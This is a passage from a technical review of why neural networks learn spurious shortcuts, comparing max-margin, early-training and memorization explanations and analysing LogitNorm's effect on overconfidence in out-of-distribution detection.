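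However, the proof covers only conditions that are far from realistic. Its values make $C_1$ more than 5 million and $C_2$ about 0.69. With 1,000 training examples, the theorem requires more than 40 million dimensions per minority example and a shortcut more than 4,000 times as large as the core feature. The corollary requires more than 100 million training examples, even with a single exception. These requirements are so extreme because the proof uses crude bounds on random fluctuations, and the worked example suggests that the effect appears under much less extreme conditions. Still, the theorem establishes only that the effect exists and doesn't show that it occurs at ordinary dataset sizes.

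### What the simulation shows

Puli and colleagues also trained a linear model on 1,000 examples from this distribution, with $d = 300$, $B = 10$ and a shortcut that matched the label 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test set. After 50,000 epochs, the model classified all the training examples correctly but fewer than 40% of the test examples. Test accuracy was about 90% where the shortcut matched the label and about 30% where it did not.

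The model, which had fewer weights than examples, clearly relied on the shortcut, but it is less clear that margin maximization was responsible. With about 100 minority examples, $d/k$ was 3, while one step of the proof alone requires more than 80. The separator constructed in the proof would have a squared length of about $4 \times 100/300 + 0.01 = 1.34$, more than the core-only separator's 1, so its margin would be smaller. For 100 minority examples, the worked example's formula gives the shortcut a share of 0.43, so the core feature would dominate. Noise in the 900 majority examples would probably reduce the shortcut's share further, because weights that memorize the minority also disturb the model's outputs on the majority.

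The trained model may therefore have been far from the max-margin direction. Puli and colleagues point out that the final training loss was around $10^{-9}$, so the optimization was not stuck at a poor solution. But a tiny loss is only weak evidence that the model was close to the max-margin direction, because the direction converges much more slowly than the loss.

Another of their experiments supports the margin account better. With $d = 800$ and a tiny penalty on the squared length of the weights, test accuracy was about 50%. The worked example's formula gives the shortcut a share of 0.66 here, so the shortest separator plausibly favors it. Larger penalties made test accuracy worse. Puli and colleagues explain that when the length of the weights is limited, relying on the shortcut and memorization achieves a lower loss than relying on the core feature.

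They found the same failure in a two-layer neural network with 200 hidden units, trained on 3,000 examples with $d = 100$. Its test accuracy was below 40% after 40,000 epochs, although its training loss was below $10^{-10}$. The theorem covers only linear models, so it doesn't establish that the network failed for the same reason.

### Why the core feature can be expensive

In the worked example, the core feature needs a large weight only because its values are small. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give a reason for favouring the shortcut that doesn't depend on small values. They started from a dataset like the one in the second step of the example, where the max-margin classifier ignores the shortcut, and asked why image classifiers still use backgrounds.

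They answer that the core information in real images is not one clean number. They converted images of handwritten digits into a large set of random features, divided the digits into two classes, and fitted max-margin classifiers to training sets of increasing size. The more examples a classifier had to fit, the longer its weight vector became. They suspect, but don't prove, that this happens because larger samples include rarer and harder examples.

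This makes a small minority group cheap to fit. Let $w_{\text{all}}$ be the shortest vector that separates the whole training set with core features alone, and $w_{\text{min}}$ the shortest that separates only the minority group. If the minority group is small, $w_{\text{min}}$ is much shorter. A classifier can then handle the majority with the shortcut and add something like $w_{\text{min}}$ for the exceptions. Nagarajan and colleagues call the gap between the two lengths a geometric skew. For a shortcut with values +1 and −1, they prove that its max-margin weight $w_{\text{sp}}$ satisfies

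$$1 - 2\sqrt{q} \;\leq\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\leq\; \frac{1}{q} - 1, \qquad q = \frac{\|w_{\text{min}}\|}{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}$$

The shortcut weight $w_{\text{sp}}$ is at least 0.8 when $q = 0.01$ and cannot be positive when $q = 1$. Reversing the shortcut on an input lowers its margin by $2w_{\text{sp}}$, so an input with a margin of 1 is misclassified once the weight exceeds 0.5. The theorem guarantees a weight above 0.5 only when $w_{\text{min}}$ is less than one sixteenth as long as $w_{\text{all}}$.

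In the digits task, accuracy on data with a reversed shortcut fell steadily as the training correlation rose from zero to perfect. Nagarajan and colleagues also trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 images with an added line whose color correlated with the class. Accuracy fell by at least 10% when the correlation changed. They attribute the drop to the larger weights needed to fit more of the images, although the theorem does not cover such networks.

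Nagarajan and colleagues describe a second cause, statistical skew, which is unrelated to the max-margin solution. In a dataset with only a core feature and a shortcut, each taking two values, let a fraction $p$ of the examples be in the majority group. Under the exponential loss, majority and minority examples pull the shortcut weight in opposite directions, and these pulls balance when the shortcut's contribution to the score reaches $\tfrac12\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 1.47 for $p = 0.95$. The core feature's contribution keeps growing as $\log t$, so the shortcut's share goes to zero very slowly. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that, without a geometric skew, the ratio of the shortcut's contribution to the core feature's shrinks as $1/\log t$, with a larger factor for stronger correlations.

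To isolate this effect in neural networks, they made two copies of an image set, with the shortcut agreeing with the label in one and disagreeing in the other. They then duplicated the majority copy until it outnumbered the minority 10 to 1. Duplicating examples doesn't change the max-margin problem, but networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the shortcut. Reliance on a shortcut after finite training therefore doesn't show that the max-margin direction favors it. The simulation by Puli and colleagues has the same problem.

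### Memorizing fewer examples

Sagawa and colleagues gave another reason in their 2020 paper: a model that relies on a noisy core feature has to memorize more examples than one that relies on the shortcut. In their setup, the two features have the same average size, but the core feature varies more. If its standard deviation is 1, it has the wrong sign in about 16% of examples. A model that relies on it has to memorize at least those examples, in both groups, while a model that relies on a nearly noise-free shortcut has to memorize only the minority group, which might be 5% of the data.

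The squared length of the shortest separator that ignores the core feature provably grows at most in proportion to the number of minority examples, apart from a constant. For the shortest separator that ignores the shortcut, it grows at least in proportion to the size of the whole training set. If minority examples are rare enough, the separator that ignores the core feature is therefore shorter.

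Their main theorem covers all separators, including those that mix the two features. The max-margin classifier misclassifies at least two thirds of the worst group if the majority outnumbers the minority at least 2,000 to 1, the shortcut has very little noise, and there are enough noise dimensions. Without noise dimensions, a classifier cannot memorize, and one trained with equal weight on each group has a worst-group error below 25% under comparable conditions.

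Experiments on real images fit this explanation. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks of increasing width on CelebA, again giving the groups equal weight. The narrowest network could not fit all the training data and had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. Networks wide enough to reach zero training error had worst-group errors above 60%. On Waterbirds, they applied logistic regression to random features of the images. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, from a model with 90 features and imperfect training accuracy, while models with zero training error had worst-group errors of at least 42.4%. Average error fell as the models grew on both datasets.

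Added capacity can change a model in other ways, so these results don't directly measure the role of memorization. However, when Sagawa and colleagues replaced the shortcut with uninformative noise in a synthetic version of the task, larger models no longer had higher worst-group error. The same was true when the majority and minority groups were the same size.

### Where the three analyses disagree

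All three compare the weight norm a model needs to use the core feature with the norm it needs to use the shortcut and fit the exceptions separately. They differ on why the core feature requires a larger norm, and on whether the model needs spare capacity.

| Analysis | Core feature | Why relying on it takes more weight | Overparameterization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puli and colleagues | Determines the label | It is small compared with the shortcut | Not needed |
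| Nagarajan and colleagues | Determines the label | Fitting more examples takes longer weight vectors | Not part of the explanation |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Predicts the label imperfectly | The model must memorize examples where it is misleading | Needed |

Puli and colleagues object that the analysis by Sagawa and colleagues relies on a noisy core feature, so it can't explain why a model uses a shortcut it doesn't need. When the core feature is noisy, the shortcut adds information, and even the best possible predictor for the training distribution uses it. This is a fair point about the theory, but in real tasks a core feature may be perfect in itself and still be noisy as the network measures it. For example, a bird's body determines its species, but a network's internal measurement of that body can still be noisy.

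Puli and colleagues object to the analysis by Nagarajan and colleagues on the grounds that a positive shortcut weight doesn't imply errors. In the two-feature example, a shortcut contribution of 0.2 and a core contribution of 0.8 still give a minority input a margin of 0.6. In Puli and colleagues' demonstration, with $d = 200$ and 1,000 examples, a linear model gave the shortcut a positive weight and still reached 100% test accuracy. Their own theorem compares the two contributions directly and so implies accuracy no better than chance on the minority group. Nagarajan and colleagues can also derive errors, but only when the geometric skew is severe.

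Puli and colleagues also discuss a 2021 analysis by Ahuja and colleagues, which concluded that the usual training method learns only the core feature when that feature is perfect. Like the second step of the worked example, that analysis used inputs without noise dimensions, so the model could not memorize exceptions.

### How much depends on scale and noise

An obvious objection is that Puli and colleagues build the result into their data by making the shortcut large and supplying noise to memorize with. The worked example's formula confirms that both matter. The shortcut contributes more than the core feature only if

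$$\frac{1}{B^2} + \frac{4k}{D} < 1$$

where $D$ is the squared length of each minority example's noise. If the shortcut is no larger than the core feature, no amount of noise is enough. If more than a quarter as many examples as $D$ are in the minority, no shortcut is large enough.

| Shortcut size $B$ | Minority examples $k$ | Noise $D$ | Shortcut's share | Margin of a new minority input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
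| 10 | 10 | 300 | 0.875 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 10 | 300 | 0.72 | −0.45 |
| 1 | 10 | 300 | 0.47 | +0.06 |
| 10 | 100 | 300 | 0.43 | +0.15 |
| 10 | 10 | 30 | 0.43 | +0.15 |
| 10 | 10 | 3,000 | 0.98 | −0.95 |

The dependence on scale is awkward because multiplying a feature by 10 adds no information but changes the max-margin direction. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that max-margin solutions depend on scale in general. If the inputs vary a lot in some direction, a small weight in that direction has a large effect on the scores. Producing a given effect through a direction with variance $\lambda$ therefore adds to the weight vector's squared length in proportion to $1/\lambda$.

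Holstege and colleagues also tested what happens when the scale differences are removed by whitening, which transforms the inputs so that every direction in which they vary has the same variance and no two are correlated. They used a synthetic dataset much like that of Puli and colleagues, with a shortcut five times as large as the core feature and 1,000 training examples. Without whitening, the classifier's accuracy on data with no shortcut correlation fell as they added noise dimensions. With whitening, accuracy was nearly perfect as long as there were fewer noise dimensions than examples, and beyond that point it was still much higher than without whitening.

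For large samples with more noise dimensions than examples, they derive the limits of the weights after whitening. With their simulation's parameters, the core feature contributes about 0.97 to the score and the shortcut about 0.02, whatever the shortcut's original scale. So the objection is correct for this kind of data. The shortcut dominates because of its scale, and removing the scale difference removes most of the reliance on it.

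The objection is weaker for real networks in one respect. A network that fits nearly every exception in Waterbirds and CelebA evidently has enough capacity to memorize them, or has found another way to fit them. The scale assumption is harder to judge because networks learn their own features. Puli and colleagues chose a large $B$ to mimic earlier findings that models usually learn shortcuts first. In effect, their theorem assumes that the shortcut is easier to learn, without explaining why, and shows that margin maximization can preserve this advantage after the training loss has almost vanished.

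The results on geometric skew make the assumption less arbitrary, since a shortcut can need little weight compared with the core features even when its values are no larger than those of the individual core features. The comparison depends on how much weight the core features together need to separate the whole training set.

### Shortcuts without margin maximization

Even if margin maximization can favor a shortcut, it may not be the main cause of shortcut learning in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) studies linear networks trained with squared error, which is minimized at finite scores and so doesn't push margins toward infinity. The data consist of clusters, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land, and the shortcut clusters contain most of the examples.

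When the cluster centers are at right angles to each other, the weight on the direction of cluster $i$ has the size

$$\frac{\pi_i \|\mu_i\|}{\sigma^2 + \pi_i\|\mu_i\|^2}$$

where $\pi_i$ is the cluster's share of the data, $\mu_i$ its center and $\sigma^2$ the average variance within clusters. If the centers have length 1 and the variance is 1, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.31 and one with 5% gets 0.05. If the variance is 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83. Group size therefore matters much more when the examples within each group vary a lot.

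This mechanism differs from margin maximization, where duplicating majority examples doesn't change the limiting direction. Lim and colleagues also prove that the shortcut can still dominate a linear network's decision boundary when the loss penalizes large margins, and they conclude that the max-margin bias is "not the only major reason for shortcut learning". Their formula describes the best linear fit to unlimited data from overlapping clusters, so it doesn't contradict the theorem for separable training sets. But their result does mean that finding a shortcut in a trained network is not, on its own, evidence that margin maximization caused it.

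## The case that the shortcut wins early in training

The margin account describes the direction that training would reach if it ran forever, while a second account describes the first steps. In the second account, gradient descent learns the shortcut first, and majority examples reach large margins while the model has hardly begun to use the core feature. The slope of cross-entropy shrinks as margins grow, so those examples then have little influence on the weights, and little signal remains for learning the core feature. Later training mostly enlarges the logits of a model that already depends on the shortcut. If this is right, a model can rely on the shortcut even when the core feature would give larger margins.

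### Which feature gets ahead

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, calculated how fast each feature grows at the start of training. The score in their model is the sum of a core part and a shortcut part with separate weights, and the network is wide enough to behave almost like a linear model. Let $u$ be the core part's contribution to the margin and $v$ the size of the shortcut's contribution. Majority examples then have margin $u + v$ and minority examples $u - v$. If the logits start at zero, the two parts grow at the rates

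$$\frac{du}{dt} = \beta_c\left[(1-\lambda)\,q_{\text{maj}} + \lambda\, q_{\text{min}}\right], \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = \beta_s\left[(1-\lambda)\,q_{\text{maj}} - \lambda\, q_{\text{min}}\right]$$

Here $\lambda$ is the minority group's share of the data, and $q_{\text{maj}}$ and $q_{\text{min}}$ are the probabilities the model assigns to the wrong label in each group. The strengths $\beta_c$ and $\beta_s$ measure how quickly the network learns the core and shortcut features. Training on either group increases the core part, but the two groups move the shortcut part in opposite directions.

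At the start, both probabilities are 0.5, so the shortcut grows faster if $\beta_s(1 - 2\lambda) > \beta_c$. Fazla and Hashemi prove that, under this condition, there is a period when the expected loss is below its initial value of $\log 2$ on majority examples and above it on minority examples. With a further approximation, they also calculate how the margins accelerate. The table uses $\lambda = 0.05$, $\beta_c = 1$ and $\beta_s = 3$.

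| Group | Initial rate of change of the margin | Initial acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | +1.85 | −1.78 |
| Minority | −0.85 | +0.92 |

Growth in the majority group's margin always slows, because the growth itself flattens the loss. Whenever the shortcut starts faster, the minority group's margin falls, and its positive acceleration means only that the fall is slowing.

The strengths of the shortcut and the core feature can also differ between examples. A minority example's loss rises at first only if its shortcut is strong enough relative to its core feature, so a model might learn a clearly visible gull in front of a faint forest from the beginning.

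To see whether a real network behaves this way, Fazla and Hashemi trained a ResNet50 on Waterbirds and recorded its logits for landbirds on land, the largest group. They also separated the birds from the backgrounds and recorded the logits for each. The logits for the backgrounds levelled off much sooner than those for the birds.

Yang, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, derived essentially the same condition for a two-layer network, measuring each feature's strength by its squared length. With balanced classes and a 95% majority, the shortcut leads if its squared length is more than 11% larger than the core feature's. They trained with squared error, so the early lead doesn't require a loss that keeps enlarging the logits.

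The lead also makes the groups distinguishable, because within a class the shortcut raises the output for majority examples and lowers it for minority examples. Yang and colleagues prove that the network's early outputs separate the two groups almost completely if the majority group is large enough and the shortcut is strong enough compared with the noise. They tested this on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which most examples of each digit have the same color. During the first two epochs, the output of a small convolutional network depended almost entirely on color, and clustering the outputs recovered the groups without group labels.

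A second theorem covers a slightly later stage, when the network has finished fitting the linear part of the task. It uses the noise-to-signal ratios of the shortcut, $R_s$, and the core feature, $R_c$, where a feature's ratio is how much it varies between examples divided by its size. If the minority groups are small, the core feature contributes at most about $\sqrt{2}\,R_s/R_c$ to the output on majority examples. When $R_s$ is a tenth of $R_c$, this limit is about 0.14, compared with a target output of +1 or −1. The theorem does not cover the rest of training.

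### How a lead can starve the core feature

The shortcut's head start would matter little if the core feature soon caught up. In the model with contributions $u$ and $v$, suppose the shortcut is so strong that $v$ adjusts almost instantly. Then $v$ rises until the gradients on it from the majority and minority groups cancel. While $u$ is still near zero, this happens at $v = \log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$, which is 2.94 when the minority share $\lambda$ is 5%.

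The model now gives the wrong label a probability of 0.05 in the majority group and 0.95 in the minority group. With $\beta_c = 1$, the core part's growth rate falls from 0.5 to 0.095. The core part overtakes the shortcut after about 24 units of time, when both contribute 1.8. Without a shortcut, it would reach 1.8 in about 7 units. So in this linear model, the shortcut delays the core feature but does not stop it. This agrees with Nagarajan and colleagues' finding that the shortcut's share slowly goes to zero when there is no geometric skew.

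Memorization could make the delay last longer. When the gradients on the shortcut cancel, half of the core feature's remaining growth comes from minority examples. If the network memorizes those examples, their loss goes to zero too, and they stop contributing to that growth. In the simulation by Puli and colleagues, the network used noise to bring training loss on the minority group close to zero, while test loss on that group stayed high.

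*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a related problem. It shows that when a class has one feature that is always present and another that appears only in some examples, the network learns the rarer feature more slowly because the frequent one has already reduced the gradient.

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) extended the idea to features of different strengths. They trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden units on points in a plane. In one arrangement, no straight line separated the classes, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, so that the horizontal coordinate alone separated the classes by a small gap. The network now ignored the vertical coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the data. Longer training, weight decay,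 dropout and a different optimizer did not bring back the curved boundary.

For their theorem, they treat the network as linear in its weights and add a penalty on the squared length of the weights. They split the training data into features at right angles to each other. Feature $j$ has strength $s_j$, and $z_j^*$ is the network's response to it at the minimum of the penalized loss. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger reduces the response to feature 2:

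$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0$$

Pezeshki and colleagues prove this for two features when the first is stronger and the two are slightly coupled, meaning that the examples carrying mainly feature 2 also carry a little of feature 1. Strengthening feature 1 increases the margins of those examples. Their loss becomes flatter, so they contribute less to learning feature 2.

The theorem is weaker support for the claim that the shortcut wins early in training than it may seem, because it concerns the minimum of the penalized loss rather than the path to it. In a linear model, that minimum is the same whichever feature the model learns first, and its direction approaches the max-margin direction as the penalty shrinks to zero. The support for the claim that the order of learning matters therefore comes from the informal argument and the experiments.

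Puli and colleagues object that the theorem's assumptions fail in their own linear task, even though a model trained on that task relies on the shortcut. The theorem requires the inner products between different examples to equal a small constant. In their simulation, the shortcut has size 10 and there are about 300 noise dimensions. After each input is multiplied by its label, an example's inner product with itself is about 400. Ignoring noise, the inner product is about 101 for two examples from the same group and −99 for two from different groups, so it is neither small nor constant. Spectral decoupling, a penalty on the logits that Pezeshki and colleagues derived from their theory, still reduces shortcut reliance in this task, so the theory can't fully explain why the penalty works.

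The objection shows that the theorem is narrow, but it doesn't refute the informal mechanism. In the simulation, the shortcut's contribution to the score initially grows 80 times as fast as the core feature's, because its strength is $10^2$ and $1 - 2\lambda$ is 0.8. The early account therefore also predicts that the model will use the shortcut first.

Puli and colleagues raise the more serious objection that a preference for simple features early in training doesn't explain why the network fails to learn the core feature later.

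### A network that learns the shortcut instead of XOR

LaBonte and Muthukumar give the most complete answer to this objection so far. They follow a network from random starting weights until it has failed on the minority group, without treating it as a linear model.

Each input consists of $d$ values, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they are equal (exclusive-or, or XOR). The third value is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples. The other values are noise. Neither of the first two values predicts the label by itself, so the network has to learn to combine them, whereas it can use the shortcut on its own.

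The network has two layers and $p$ neurons:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p} a_j \max(0,\; w_j \cdot x)$$

LaBonte and Muthukumar train both layers together on the logistic loss and draw a fresh batch of examples at every step, so the network has no fixed set of exceptions to memorize. Their result shows that a network can come to depend on a shortcut without the memorization that the margin account requires.

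Training begins with a very short phase, Ia, in which each neuron's weight on the shortcut, $w_s$, comes to have the same sign as its output weight, $a$. A neuron pushes the score toward the shortcut's value only if these signs match. In some neurons they differ at first, and the gradient moves $w_s$ through zero. With step size $\eta$, this takes on the order of $\sqrt{\log d/d}\,/\,\eta$ steps.

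In phase Ib, the shortcut weight grows exponentially. Each step increases its size by roughly

$$\eta\left(|w_s| + \theta\right)$$

where $\theta$ is the length of a neuron's initial weight vector. The core weights can also grow exponentially, but in their case the constant term is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, ignoring logarithms. With 10,000 dimensions, this factor is 100. The shortcut thus gets a large head start, even though nothing suppresses the core feature yet. By the end of the phase, after about $\log\log d\,/\,\eta$ steps, the shortcut determines nearly every prediction.

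Phase II takes up most of the training. Typical margins are now close to some value $\gamma$ in the majority group and $-\gamma$ in the minority group, and the shortcut weight changes at each step by about

$$\eta\, w_s \left(1 - \lambda - \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma}}\right)$$

The bracket is near $\tfrac12 - \lambda$ when $\gamma$ is small and near $e^{-\gamma} - \lambda$ when $\gamma$ is large. The shortcut's growth therefore slows sharply as $\gamma$ increases, but it continues as long as $\lambda < e^{-\gamma}$. The growth of the core weights is also limited by a factor of $e^{-\gamma}$, roughly the slope of the loss on a majority example, so larger majority margins slow the learning of the core feature more.

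The main theorem states that, with probability at least $1 - d^{-C}$ for a large constant $C$, the network ends this phase with

$$\text{majority accuracy} \geq 1 - d^{-C}, \qquad \text{minority accuracy} \leq d^{-C}$$

As the dimension grows, the network thus gets almost every majority example right and almost every minority example wrong. Training lasts about as many steps as the same kind of network needs to learn XOR without the shortcut. With suitable starting weights, the number of examples is also the same up to logarithmic factors, so a lack of data alone doesn't explain the failure.

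The theorem requires the minority share to shrink faster than $1/\log d$ because $\gamma$ grows to about $\log\log d$ during phase II, at which point $e^{-\gamma}$ is about $1/\log d$. If the minority share were larger than this, the shortcut weight would stop growing. Phase I doesn't need this assumption, so the shortcut's early lead also holds for a fixed minority share.

The final margins are fairly small. Ignoring constants, a margin of $\log\log d$ is 1.9 for 1,000 dimensions, which would give the wrong label a probability of only 0.87. The theorem explains why the network makes errors on nearly the whole minority group, but any higher confidence in the wrong labels would have to develop later, as the logits continue to grow.

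The proof covers only two-layer networks, inputs of +1 and −1, and a single shortcut competing with a single core feature. Training on fresh batches also differs from ordinary training, which reuses the same images for many epochs.

### When the minority share stays fixed

The minority share in Waterbirds is 5% regardless of how many pixels the images have, so LaBonte and Muthukumar also studied the case where $\lambda$ doesn't shrink.

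In that case, the shortcut weight stops growing when $\gamma$ reaches $\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$, the same balance point as in the linear model. Above that value, the minority examples outweigh the majority and push the shortcut weight back down. This keeps the majority margins from increasingly suppressing the core feature.

In simulations with 100 dimensions, the core feature overtook the shortcut if the minority share was large enough. Several neurons began to learn the core feature around step 500, and the network eventually classified both groups perfectly. It still represented the shortcut, with some neurons specialized in the shortcut and others in the core feature, and little overlap between them. When the minority share was small, minority margins stayed strongly negative.

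LaBonte and Muthukumar describe this as preliminary evidence, and they support it with a calculation for a single idealized neuron. If the shortcut has reached its balance point and the core weight is still small, the core weight grows exponentially at the rate

$$R = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

and catches up with the shortcut weight after a time

$$\tau = \frac{1}{R}\,\log\frac{\sqrt{\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}}}{w_0}$$

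where $w_0$ is the core weight at the beginning of this period. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. The table uses $w_0 = 0.001$.

| Minority share | Growth rate of the core weight | Time to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | 18 |
| 5% | 0.28 | 27 |
| 1% | 0.091 | 84 |
| 0.1% | 0.014 | 571 |

When the minority share is small, the catch-up time is roughly inversely proportional to it, apart from a logarithmic factor. This could help explain why rare exceptions are a problem in practice, since training may end before the core feature catches up. However, the calculation treats some upper bounds from the proof as exact growth rates and ignores interactions between neurons.

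The result also weakens the strongest version of the early account, because the shortcut's lead appears to be temporary when the data is fresh and the minority share is fixed. That lead can explain lasting reliance on the shortcut only in combination with another factor, such as very rare exceptions, training that stops early or memorization of the minority examples.

### What longer training would show

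Longer training can distinguish the two accounts. Under the margin account, longer training brings the model closer to the max-margin direction. If that direction favors the shortcut, reliance on the shortcut should persist or increase, even in a model that initially used the core feature. Under the early account, longer training gives the core feature time to catch up, so reliance on the shortcut should fall unless the minority gradient has disappeared. If reliance doesn't change, the result is consistent with both accounts.

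The evidence is mixed. The simulations with a fixed minority share show the fall that the early account predicts, but on fresh data. The experiment with points in a plane showed no change after longer training. The linear simulation by Puli and colleagues is inconclusive. Its model still relied on the shortcut after 50,000 epochs, but that may only be because it was still far from the max-margin direction.

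When Nagarajan and colleagues duplicated majority images, the model relied more on the shortcut. This result somewhat favors the explanation based on early training, because duplication strengthens the shortcut's early advantage but leaves the max-margin direction unchanged. The experiment does not show whether the greater reliance would persist with much longer training.

Any such test has to measure reliance separately from confidence, because growing logits raise the loss on misclassified minority examples even if the model's relative reliance on the two features stays the same. The ratio of minority to majority margins on new data is therefore a better measure of reliance than the minority loss.

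Researchers could also train identical networks on a fixed dataset and on fresh examples with the same minority share. If reliance on the shortcut fell with fresh examples but persisted on the fixed dataset, memorization would be the likely reason. An early lead could then explain why the network first used the shortcut, while memorizing the exceptions removed the pressure to give it up. To check whether the margin bias also favors the shortcut, researchers could take a network that already uses the core feature and continue training it on the fixed dataset. A gradual shift to the shortcut would be hard to explain by an early lead, because the shortcut would not have had one.

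## The case that logit size causes overconfidence

The margin and early-learning accounts explain why a model relies on the wrong feature. Wei and colleagues instead ask why a network is so confident about inputs it has no basis for classifying. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are animals and vehicles, and tested them on photographs of house numbers. None of the ten labels fits a house number, yet an ordinary network can give one of them a probability that rounds to 1. Wei and colleagues attribute this overconfidence to the size of the logits, which LogitNorm removes from the training loss.

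### Larger logits, same predictions

For an example that the model already classifies correctly, scaling up the logits $f$ lowers the loss without changing the prediction. The model's confidence depends on the norm $\|f\|$ and on the direction of the logits, given by the unit vector $\hat{f}$. Suppose there are ten classes and the correct class's component of $\hat{f}$ exceeds each of the others by 0.5. The model then gives the correct class a probability of 0.575 at a norm of 5, 0.985 at 12.8 and 0.99997 at 25.

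Training can also increase the logits for unfamiliar images, which don't contribute to the loss, because the same weights produce them. Wei and colleagues tracked the logits of WRN-40-2, a 40-layer image network, during training on CIFAR-10. The average norm rose both for CIFAR-10 images and for unfamiliar street-level photographs of house numbers from SVHN. They report average norms of 12.8 for CIFAR-10 and 10.9 for SVHN with cross-entropy training.

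At norms this large, the difference between the two groups barely affects confidence. With the same lead of 0.5, a norm of 10.9 still gives a probability of 0.96. A network's confidence on house numbers would drop noticeably only if it produced a much more ambiguous direction for them.

### Removing the norm from the loss

Ideally, training would minimize cross-entropy while holding the norm of the logits constant. Constrained optimization is difficult in deep networks, so LogitNorm divides each logit vector by its own norm and by a temperature $\tau$ before applying softmax:

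$$L_{\text{LogitNorm}} = -\log \frac{e^{f_y/(\tau\|f\|)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{f_j/(\tau\|f\|)}}$$

Multiplying all the logits by a positive number leaves this loss unchanged. Its gradient with respect to the logits is

$$\nabla_f L_{\text{LogitNorm}} = \frac{1}{\tau\|f\|}\left(I - \hat{f}\hat{f}^{\top}\right)(p - e_y)$$

where $p$ is the vector of training probabilities and $e_y$ has a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. The factor $p - e_y$ is the usual cross-entropy gradient, and the matrix removes its component along $f$. The model can therefore lower the loss only by turning the logit vector.

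The normalized vector has length $1/\tau$, so each of its components lies between $-1/\tau$ and $1/\tau$, and the correct one can lead another by at most $2/\tau$. From this, Wei and colleagues derive a lower bound on the loss:

$$L_{\text{LogitNorm}} \geq \log\left(1 + (k-1)\,e^{-2/\tau}\right)$$

With ten classes and $\tau = 1$, the loss cannot fall below 0.797. They argue that this high minimum makes optimization difficult and recommend a much smaller temperature.

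The true minimum is higher, because a vector of length $1/\tau$ cannot have one component at $1/\tau$ and all the others at $-1/\tau$. The correct component can exceed all the others by at most $\sqrt{k/(k-1)}/\tau$. Substituting this gap into the loss gives the following values for ten classes.

| Temperature $\tau$ | Length of normalized logits | Bound from the paper | Lowest possible loss | Highest possible probability |
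|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.797 | 1.42 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.153 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.0004 | 0.045 | 0.956 |
| 0.1 | 10 | $2\times10^{-8}$ | 0.0002 | 0.9998 |
| 0.04 | 25 | $2\times10^{-21}$ | $3\times10^{-11}$ | $1 - 3\times10^{-11}$ |

LogitNorm stops the logits in the loss from growing, but it fixes their length at a scale where the model can still give every training label a probability close to 1. The CIFAR-10 experiments set the temperature $\tau$ to 0.04, so the normalized logits have length 25, about twice the average norm under ordinary cross-entropy. Every temperature considered, from 0.001 to 0.05, gives a length of at least 20.

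### Why the network becomes less confident

At test time, the network applies softmax to the original logits, without dividing them by their norm or by $\tau$. Their average norm is only 1.48 on CIFAR-10 images and 0.49 on images of house numbers. With ten classes, the highest probability softmax can give is 0.35 at a norm of 1.48 and 0.16 at a norm of 0.49, which is close to the 0.10 of a uniform guess.

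The LogitNorm loss ignores the length of the logit vector, so it does not favor short logits. Weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks the weights slightly at each step, is a plausible reason for the small norms. Ordinary cross-entropy counteracts this shrinkage because larger logits can lower the loss, but LogitNorm does not.

The much smaller norms for house numbers are harder to explain. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of why LogitNorm helps, and they analyze only why cross-entropy enlarges the logits. Their comparison with a simpler method, which adds a penalty proportional to the logit norm to ordinary cross-entropy, suggests that small logits are not enough. They measured how often unfamiliar images were mistaken for familiar ones, averaged over six image collections.

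| Training loss | Norm, CIFAR-10 images | Norm, house numbers | Ratio | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.80 | 10.91 | 1.2 | 49.5% |
| With logit penalty | 1.90 | 1.74 | 1.1 | 57.6% |
| LogitNorm | 1.48 | 0.49 | 3.0 | 15.7% |

The penalty shrank the logits almost as much as LogitNorm did, but it made detection worse. The penalty is also hard to tune, and a large one sometimes prevented training from converging. Large logits are necessary for probabilities near 1, but for telling familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, the relative size of their logits matters more than the overall size.

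### The 2022 experiments

The last column of that table is the false-positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95), which measures how well a model detects unfamiliar images, a task called out-of-distribution detection. The evaluator sets the confidence threshold so that 95% of test images from the known classes pass. FPR95 is the percentage of unfamiliar images that also pass.

Wei and colleagues trained separate WRN-40-2 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each for 200 epochs. They tuned the temperature on images of random noise, not on the test datasets. All the rates below use the network's highest softmax probability as its confidence.

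| Unfamiliar images | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, LogitNorm | CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | CIFAR-100, LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 64.1% | 28.6% | 84.1% | 70.7% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 50.3% | 8.0% | 79.1% | 46.0% |
| Scenes, cropped (LSUN-C) | 33.3% | 2.4% | 67.9% | 13.9% |
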